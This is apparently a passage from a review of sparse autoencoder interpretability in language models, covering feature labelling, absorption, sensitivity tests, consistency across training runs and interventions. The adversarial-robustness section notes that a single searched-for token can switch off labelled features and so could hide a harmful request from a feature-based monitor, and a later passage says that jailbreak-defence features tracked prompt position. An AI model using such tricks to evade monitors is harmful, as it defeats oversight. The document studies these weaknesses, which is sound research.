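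Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the feature's weak firing on similar bridges and other landmarks. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or to separate central examples from related ones. The SAE might have failed to separate two features, overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong. Which explanation is correct affects whether the feature is a concept of this bridge. If weak firing represents low confidence, a weak response to another bridge is a reasonable mistake. If the label is wrong, the feature may really be about something like famous sights near San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues had observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that the SAE does not depend heavily on them.

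When the researchers clamped the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the label only on inputs that activated the feature, yet it also predicted the feature's effect in conversations where it was normally inactive. But Grindrod notes that steering is somewhat artificial, since it pushes a feature to a level it would not usually reach and often breaks the model. The same result would also be expected if the feature only made words about the bridge more likely.

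Two less famous features from the same study passed harder tests of recognition. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also fired on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. The other seemed to represent addition. It fired on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add numbers, but not when the code defined it to multiply them. A feature that detected only the name would have fired both times. The addition feature also fired when "bar" called another function to do the adding.

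### Labels that models write and score

Researchers can't examine millions of features this closely, so they mostly use language models to label them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods. In the standard one, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 describes a neuron from the texts that strongly activate it. A second model, called the simulator, is given only the description and a new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

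Newer methods give the second model simpler tasks. In detection scoring, it decides whether a whole text activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges only the highlighted words. With any of these methods, a low score could mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the description is poor, or that the second model is bad at applying it. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score might come from the second model's own skill at spotting patterns.

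Like a probe's specificity, these scores also depend on the mixture of texts in the test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) labelled features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and reported an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. The precision means that when a label led the scorer to expect a feature to fire, it did so 85% of the time. That sounds like high sensitivity, but a scorer that guessed at random would be right half the time on these tests, so firing and silence were about equally common. Suppose that a feature with the same scores fires on only 1 in every 100 ordinary texts:

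In the test, with 100 firing and 100 silent texts: the label fits 64 firing texts and about 11 silent ones

In 10,000 ordinary texts, 100 of which activate the feature: the label fits 64 firing texts and about 1,120 silent ones

Sensitivity in ordinary text ≈ 64 / (64 + 1,120) ≈ 5%

The features that Andrylie and colleagues labelled fire much more often than this, so the correction for them would be smaller. But a label for a rare feature could score well even if the feature doesn't fire on most of the texts the label fits.

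A label can also leave out a feature's most important property. Andrylie and colleagues show the automatic labels of two features that fire mainly on English. One label mentions conversational fragments, filler words and pronouns, and the other mentions numbers, dates and punctuation. Neither mentions English, perhaps because the example texts shown with the labels were all in English and the labelling model had no text in other languages to compare them with.

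A newer method, in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), skips the example texts. It injects the feature's direction into a language model's activations and has the model describe it. Another model then compares the description with a reference label, and counts it as correct if either is a subset of the other or if the two are strongly associated. This is a loose test of what a feature is about, since "bridges" would match "the Golden Gate Bridge". The descriptions of one feature, "utmost care, respect, or seriousness" and "utmost importance", agree well enough. But the feature always activated most strongly on the word "utmost", so it might have more to do with the word than with seriousness.

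### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most labels rest on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which are a tiny and unusual sample. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They ran BERT, an early language model, on four collections of text and looked at the ten sentences in each that most activated a given neuron. ("Neuron" here means one number in the layer's output, not a unit inside the MLP block.) For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences depended on the collection:

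- **Questions from the website Quora:** people asking what a song means.
- **Passages from Wikipedia:** historical events, in sentences that begin with a date.
- **Novels:** characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Someone who had used only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a neuron for the meaning of songs. That label would have rested on the ten sentences, out of 164,246 in the collection, or about 0.006%.

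Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron or direction most strongly or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but for only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences. They also found patterns for 82% of random directions, about the same as for neurons. In image networks, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that a random rotation removed most of the matches between units and concepts.

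Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. First, it gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Second, each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection may have nothing to do with those in another. A direction can therefore have coherent top examples in every collection without representing any single concept. Along some directions, however, certain words became steadily more or less common in several collections, which suggests that some meanings hold across datasets. This is a reason to test a label on more than one kind of text.

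SAE training encourages features to be inactive on most inputs, so this problem may affect SAE features less than it affects BERT's neurons. But researchers also label SAE features from top examples, which can't show where a feature fails to fire.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic reason why SAE features miss cases. They studied the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". The model itself still handled the word correctly, and a linear probe on the same activations detected that it started with S. A different feature, which responds only to variants of "short", fired instead.

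The cause is the same sparsity penalty that favours a single *blue square* feature over separate ones for *blue* and *square*. In a simplified version:

1. The model represents "short" by adding a direction for starting with S to a direction for the word itself.
2. The SAE lowers its penalty by tilting the "short" feature until it points halfway between the two directions and can rebuild the activation alone.
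3. The S feature now has to stay silent on "short", because firing would add the S direction a second time.
4. On words that have no such feature of their own, the S feature fires as before.

The narrower feature has absorbed part of the general one. Absorption needs no extra features, whereas covering every combination of colour and shape takes a larger dictionary. It also can't be detected from the S feature's activations, because they all fit the label "starts with S".

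Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When the team made one feature occur only together with a more common one, the SAE's version of the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

They then checked that the "short" feature in Gemma carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main S feature normally does, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating only the part outside the S direction did not cause this damage.

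To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which no feature for the letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature pointed partly along the letter's direction and clearly had the largest effect when ablated. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, since their measure excludes cases where several features absorb the letter together or where the letter's main feature fires weakly. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design that learns hierarchies of features, still uses this first-letter test.

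Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. One SAE had separate features for lower-case and capital L. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature became eleven narrower ones in their largest dictionary. A researcher can usually find the pieces of a split feature and treat them as a group. The exceptions that absorption creates seem arbitrary, so researchers are unlikely to look for them. A feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on a common kind of deception because that kind has its own feature. This gap would be a fault in the SAE's description of the model, and the model's own concept might be complete.

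### Sensitivity to similar texts

The first-letter test only works for a concept that someone has already labelled. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a test that doesn't need labels. They collected 15 texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. For a feature that fired on watermelons, the new texts included one about a pregnant woman who craved watermelon.

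Most features did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The problem could have been the new texts, so people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

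Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, averaging 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Absorption would produce this trend, though the study doesn't isolate the cause. Even Matryoshka SAEs showed the same decline.

These averages probably make the features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often and still fired on short extracts, which excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. The new texts were also close imitations of the old ones. A watermelon feature could get a perfect score and still not fire on French text about watermelons or on photographs of them, much as the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied did not fire on the French phrase.

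A lack of response can also make a feature look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature may fail to respond to unfamiliar inputs, which looks like good specificity, but also respond poorly to familiar examples of its own concept. Their experiments with photographs suggest that much of the relevant information never reaches the features. A classifier trained on the original representation had an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The gap is large, although the classifier had the advantage of learning from labels.

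### Small changes to the input

If features stand for concepts, a change that leaves the meaning alone should leave most of them alone. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token in a text and recorded which features were active before and after. They did this in two ways:

| Change | Overlap with the original active features | Effect on individually chosen features |
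|---|---|---|
| A token found by an automated search for the most disruptive change | About 20–30% | Switched off about 90% of the active ones |
| A synonym for one word | About 66–73% | Switched none on or off |

The figures for the disruptive tokens come from the researchers' main example, an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. In the synonym test, roughly 30% of the active features changed, but none of the chosen ones did. The researchers had chosen the features that were most or least active on the original text, so most of the changes were presumably among features that were only just active.

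Li and colleagues argue that the fragility is in the SAE, not the model. They trained linear probes on the model's own activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the disruptive changes, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This shows that the model kept track of that property, but not that every change in the features was a mistake. One new token, such as "not", can alter a sentence a good deal, and some features ought to respond to it. The result is more worrying for monitoring, because Li and colleagues could also switch off features with clear, consistent labels, and anyone trying to hide a harmful request from a monitor could search for a token that does the same.

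### Across languages and pictures

Whether languages share a feature depends partly on the layer. Andrylie and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on 15 languages and found 540 features, out of about two million, that belonged to a single language by a strict standard. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the view that a model converts text from different languages into a common form, processes it, and then converts the result back into a particular language. A researcher who examined only a late layer might find separate features for each language and wrongly conclude that the model had no shared concept, even if there was one a few layers earlier.

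Results are also mixed across pictures and text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows four dog-related features in a model that takes both. One fired on dogs and another on dogs' tongues, in both pictures and text. A third fired on pugs only in pictures, and a fourth on Pomeranians only in text. The last two might reflect separate states in the model for seeing a breed and reading about it, or the SAE might have split a single state that the model uses for both.

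A feature that appears in every language may not have the same effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features that recurred across four translation settings, but only one reliably promoted translation across other language pairs.

### Surface cues that are just as steady

A feature can fire consistently across languages because of something superficial that all the inputs share. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that were most consistently active while models solved problems in six languages. Several of these features fired on the full stop or colon just before the final answer, and they were consistent across languages because the answers were always numbers. They may well help the model recognise that an answer is coming, but their consistency is not evidence that they are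 involved in reasoning.

Researchers can expose such cues by inserting them where the concept is absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took tokens that strongly activated supposed reasoning features and put them into passages that contained no reasoning. The researchers classed a feature as token-driven if this greatly increased its activity. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, report that many of the features failed this test and were tracking particular words.

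Lin and colleagues propose a measure that needs no inserted words or labels. They calculate how much each earlier token influences a feature's activation, then how widely that influence is spread. The measure is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token and 3 bits if it comes equally from eight. When they paired a feature that depended on context with one that depended on a single token, the context-dependent feature scored higher 73–84% of the time.

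Researchers used features to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, often by wrapping it in other text. A different group examined those features and found that most of the effective ones responded to position in the prompt, not to harmful intent. The features worked as a defence, but a label such as "harmful request" would have been wrong.

How much of the input a feature depends on does not show whether it represents a concept, however. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could depend on three neighbouring tokens and still represent the bridge, and a feature for the layout of legal documents could depend on a whole page. To tell a cue from a concept, a researcher needs inputs that contain one without the other, such as a harmful request with no disguise and a soup recipe inside the usual disguise. A feature that fires on the soup recipe but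 not on the harmful request is tracking the disguise. Some labels don't allow this test. All text in Arabic script contains Arabic characters, so even a perfect score for the Arabic-script feature could not show that the model represents anything beyond the characters.

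## Repeated training runs: whether the same feature comes back

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called a seed. Researchers can train a second SAE from a different seed on the same activations from the same language model. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" reflects something in the model, the second SAE should find it too. If it doesn't, the first seed had some part in producing the feature.

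Testing a feature on varied inputs can't show whether it will come back when the SAE is retrained. A feature could fire on the bridge in English, Russian and photographs and still appear in only one of ten SAE training runs. That would count against its being a real unit of the model. Anyone who relied on the feature would also have to find and label the features again after retraining the SAE.

### Matching features from two runs

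Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To find counterparts, researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the projection of one direction on another when both have length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign.

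Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. A match this close hardly ever happens by chance, but the two directions can still be about 45 degrees apart.

The simplest method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which lets several features share one partner. A stricter method uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Averaging the similarities in that pairing gives the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For dictionaries A and B with n features each:

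MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(a, b)| over one-to-one pairings

Take two dictionaries with two features each:

A: a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1)

B: b₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (0, 1)

Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂: (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8

Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁: (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

The MCC is the larger value, 0.8. But only one of the two pairs reaches 0.7, so the same dictionaries share 50% of their features. The matching method matters here too. The nearest neighbour of b₁ is a₂, at 0.8, so someone who started from B and allowed shared partners would find a match for both features.

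### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random seeds differing. Every SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if the one-to-one pairing matched it to the same feature in the other SAE for both directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

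SAEs trained with different random seeds on Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another model given that label predicted whether the feature would fire with about 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The feature's assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. So a good label is weak evidence that a feature will come back, and any single SAE probably misses some features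 that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### When a dictionary is unique

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and that SAEs can achieve a high level of it. Part of their case is mathematical. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually rebuild an activation in infinitely many ways, so one might expect different runs to settle on different dictionaries. Sparsity can remove that freedom. They adapt a 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, which says that two dictionaries must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale, under these conditions:

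- **Sparsity:** each dictionary describes every activation with at most k features.
- **Exact reconstruction:** both dictionaries rebuild the activations without error.
- **The spark condition:** within a dictionary, two different combinations of at most k features never add up to the same activation.
- **Coverage:** the data contain a sufficiently varied set of combinations. For a dictionary of d features, a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples is enough, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d.

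TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries for each activation, satisfy the sparsity condition by design, and Song and colleagues argue that training also encourages exact reconstruction and the spark condition. In practice, SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, and a dictionary that contains *blue*, *square* and *blue square* can violate the spark condition because *blue* plus *square* gives the same activation as *blue square* alone. The theorem's figure for coverage is about 10¹³³ examples for a dictionary of 16,384 features with 20 active at a time, while the SAEs in the study trained on 500 million tokens.

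That figure is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Song and colleagues also built artificial activations from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. For this setup, the theorem's figure is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. With only 50,000, a TopK SAE recovered the true features with an MCC of 0.97, while a standard SAE, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, reached 0.63. The theorem explains how a sparse dictionary could be unique, but whether the dictionaries for a language model come close to that has to be tested.

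On real activations, the TopK SAEs did fairly well, with an MCC between runs of 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B. Paired features that were more similar also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the paired features' labels were from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar features averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

### Why 30% and 0.80 can both be right

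The MCC of 0.80 and the 30% shared figure measure different things. The MCC averages similarities, so a pair at 0.6 still contributes to it, whereas a threshold of 0.7 would reject that pair. In addition, Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. If only 30% of pairs reached 0.7, the average could be at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, and that would require those pairs to be identical and all the others to fall just short of the threshold.

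The SAEs also differed. For each design, Song and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia, this was 20 active features, the smallest number they tried. Their dictionary for that model had 16,384 features, an eighth as many as the one on Llama. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features, so one would expect less overlap between the Llama SAEs. The 0.80 is roughly what a well-chosen SAE can achieve on a small model, and it is an average over features whose similarity on Pythia ranged from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

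The studies disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK well above the standard SAE, which scored only 0.47 on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found the standard SAE more consistent, and earlier work with smaller standard SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of features were shared between runs. One likely reason for the disagreement is dead features, which almost never fire. Training barely changes them, so they are unlikely to match any feature in another run. The standard SAEs that scored 0.47 had many dead features, which pulled their average down.

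### How often each feature returns

A comparison of two runs cannot distinguish a feature that almost always returns from one that returned by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, using the same data in the same order. They chose one SAE as a reference and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

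reappearance probability = number of other runs with a feature at similarity 0.7 or more / 95

They called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more of 95), and unstable if it returned in at most 5% (four or fewer). Roughly half of the features were stable, and 8–10% were unstable. On average, another run contained a match for about three quarters of the features. That is much higher than the 30% on Llama, but the test was also easier because it ignored encoder directions. It also let features share a match, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

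Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features mattered by setting some features to zero and feeding the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Even so, removing unstable features only slightly worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, much less than removing stable ones did.

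The labels also differed. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

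Unstable features may still matter, because the measured effects are averages over ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 will look unimportant in such an average, whatever it does on that token. A safety team might care most about a feature like this, for instance one for a rare kind of dangerous request. Song and colleagues also found that the rarest features are the least consistent.

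### Different axes for the same space

When a feature fails to return, the new SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same thing with different directions. Suppose that one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Another run finds a feature in the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its similarity to each axis is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, which is below 0.7, so it counts as missing from the first run. Yet it lies entirely within the space that the first three features span. A whole dictionary can fail in this way. Suppose that the second run finds these three features instead:

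(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

One run's features lie along the axes. The other run's features are at right angles to one another and span the same space, but none has a similarity above 0.667 to any axis, so the two runs have no features in common even though they share the whole subspace.

Sparsity often favours one set of axes. If most activations lie along the first three directions, a dictionary containing those directions can represent each of these activations with one active feature. But if the activations are spread evenly in every direction, both dictionaries have the same loss, and which one training finds depends on the seed. A concept that takes up several dimensions could produce such an even spread.

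Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different runs share a space. The unstable features of one run occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and the main directions of their space fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of the same run. However, the space had roughly 450–500 effective dimensions out of 768, and a space that large contains much of almost any direction. Stronger evidence came from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions. It did nearly as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on, so the unstable features occur in similar regions each time.

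They also checked whether this could happen when the true features are known. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features spread throughout the space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs recovered much of the plane but not the individual directions within it, even though the researchers had built those directions into the data. This arrangement also violates the spark condition, since many pairs of directions in a plane can add up to the same point. The experiment shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

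### Dictionary size and canonical units

The features an SAE finds also depend on its dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether larger SAEs converge on a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller units). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of different sizes.

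One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert features from a larger SAE and measure how its reconstructions change. If a feature improves them, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it makes them worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new feature duplicated it. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Inserting features like these generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions.

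Other features in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of existing ones, the result of feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one, as *blue square* would resemble both *blue* and *square*. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether those directions had parts. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that they labelled science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

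The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The second SAE also has its own dictionary size, so its parts may not be the smallest ones. But the results still count against the hope that a large enough dictionary will list the model's true units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

A direction that can be broken down into other directions can still be a concept. A model could re-identify Einstein, as Millikan requires, even if its direction for him overlaps with those for science and fame. Fodor's condition on constituents would count against a network that represented *blue square* but not blue and square separately. However, the network may represent colour and shape separately even when the SAE combines them.

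Larger dictionaries can make features more or less consistent across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries four times as large, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in the middle of Pythia-160M.

### Designs and training methods that raise consistency

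On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several SAE designs with dictionaries of the same size:

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
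| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several levels of sparsity) | 64 | 88% | 3% | 72% |

The most consistent SAE design also left the largest part of the activations unreconstructed. An SAE could find the same features in every run because it reconstructs only the common, easy parts of the activations, so consistency scores are hard to compare unless the SAEs reconstruct equally well.

Longer training helps up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the amount of training text from ten million to ten billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after a small fraction of the data, but the features took much longer to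 settle. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, just 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. An SAE's good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that its features will last.

Ghosh and colleagues also show why a counterpart has to be close. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of the features, but agreement alone was weak evidence that the two features responded to the same thing. In one pair from another SAE, with a similarity of around 0.5, the feature from the small run fired on medical words and its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

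Researchers can also train for consistency directly. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the strictly shared portion of the live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the features died. In one comparison, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live. If 35% of those were shared, the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Steering with the surviving features worked in 13% of attempts, up from 6%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this separately.

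Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that returned most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires several training runs but avoids the trade-off between consistency and reconstruction in the table.

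### The same feature in another model

Retraining the SAE shows how much a feature depends on the SAE. To apply Fodor's requirement that concepts be public, we need to know whether other networks learn the same feature. That is harder to test because each network has its own activation space. The direction (1, 0, 0) in one model has no particular relation to (1, 0, 0) in another, so the cosine similarity between their directions can't show whether the two models share a feature.

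One solution is to pair features that fire on the same text, then check whether the paired features are arranged similarly in the two spaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this and reports similar arrangements across a range of language models. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses SAE features to compare transformers with Mamba. Comparing neurons would not work, because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons of an MLP block. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary for several language models.

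Even if two models arrange their features similarly, the individual features may not correspond. Both models could place emotions close together and far from programming terms, yet divide the emotions differently. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models might be the same. They might perform the same function, develop at the same stage of training, sit in similar positions, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Parts can match in some of these ways but not others. Trott examined attention heads (units within the attention block) that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random seeds per size. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their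 positions were less consistent.

Doing the same job is probably the most relevant of the five for concepts, since Millikan allows two thinkers to share a concept even if they recognise the thing by different cues.

### Shared artefacts and real features that vanish

A feature that returns in every run could still be an artifact of the SAE. All the runs use the same loss, so if one feature for *blue square* gives a lower loss than separate features for *blue* and *square*, it does so whatever the seed. Feature absorption also results from the sparsity penalty, not from chance. SAEs can also agree because they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They suggest that this may explain why another team could match features so well between neighbouring layers.

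A feature that doesn't reappear in another run could still be real. Suppose a model has 100 equally useful features and an SAE has room for only 30. If each run finds a random 30, two runs will share only about 30% of their features, even though all of them are real.

An SAE with too many dictionary entries can have a similar problem. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the dictionary had 160 entries for 80 true features. Its best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the MCC between runs was only 0.77. Each run had learned several good versions of the same feature, and these varied between runs. The features were accurate, and the low consistency came from the spare entries.

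Consistency is therefore most informative when the runs differ in more than their seeds. If a bridge feature returns in SAEs with different sparsity rules, dictionary sizes and training texts, it is less likely to be a quirk of one loss. If it disappears, a researcher can check whether several features in the new dictionary together span its direction and fire on the same passages about the bridge. If they do, the model may well represent the bridge, but it would be a mistake to treat any single direction as the concept.

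## Interventions: whether the model uses the feature

An SAE feature could fire on the Golden Gate Bridge in every language and appear in every training run, so that researchers could detect the bridge from the activations, yet have no effect on what the model does. Most of the accounts of concepts require more. Fodor requires effects that fit the content, Millikan requires the model to use at one encounter what it learned at another, and Harding's second criterion is that the system uses the information. To test for use, researchers change the activations and measure the effects downstream.

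### Ablating, steering and swapping

A capable language model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher might find a candidate feature for Texas that fires in the middle layers, although the prompt does not contain the word "Texas".

The researcher could ablate the Texas direction, steer with the one for California, or combine the two in a swap, which takes Texas out and puts California in at a similar strength. The likely results depend on what the feature does:

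| Intervention | The model reasons with the feature | The feature only promotes a word | Nothing downstream uses the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate Texas | Other capitals replace "Austin" | "Austin" stays | "Austin" stays |
| Steer with California | "Sacramento" becomes more likely | "California" becomes more likely | "Austin" stays |
| Swap Texas for California | "Sacramento" | "California" becomes more likely | "Austin" stays |

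An ablation can mislead whether or not the answer changes. Removing almost anything from an activation may damage the output, so a worse answer doesn't show that the model needed the Texas feature in particular. If the answer stays the same, the model may still normally use the feature, because another part of the model may have compensated for its removal. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that some components of language models do little until a researcher ablates another component, and then take over its function.

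Steering shows what a direction can do at the chosen strength, which may be far above anything the model produces by itself. A successful swap is harder to explain in other ways, because it has to produce one particular new answer. General damage would rarely produce "Sacramento", and a direction that only promoted its own name would produce "California".

### Removing what a probe finds

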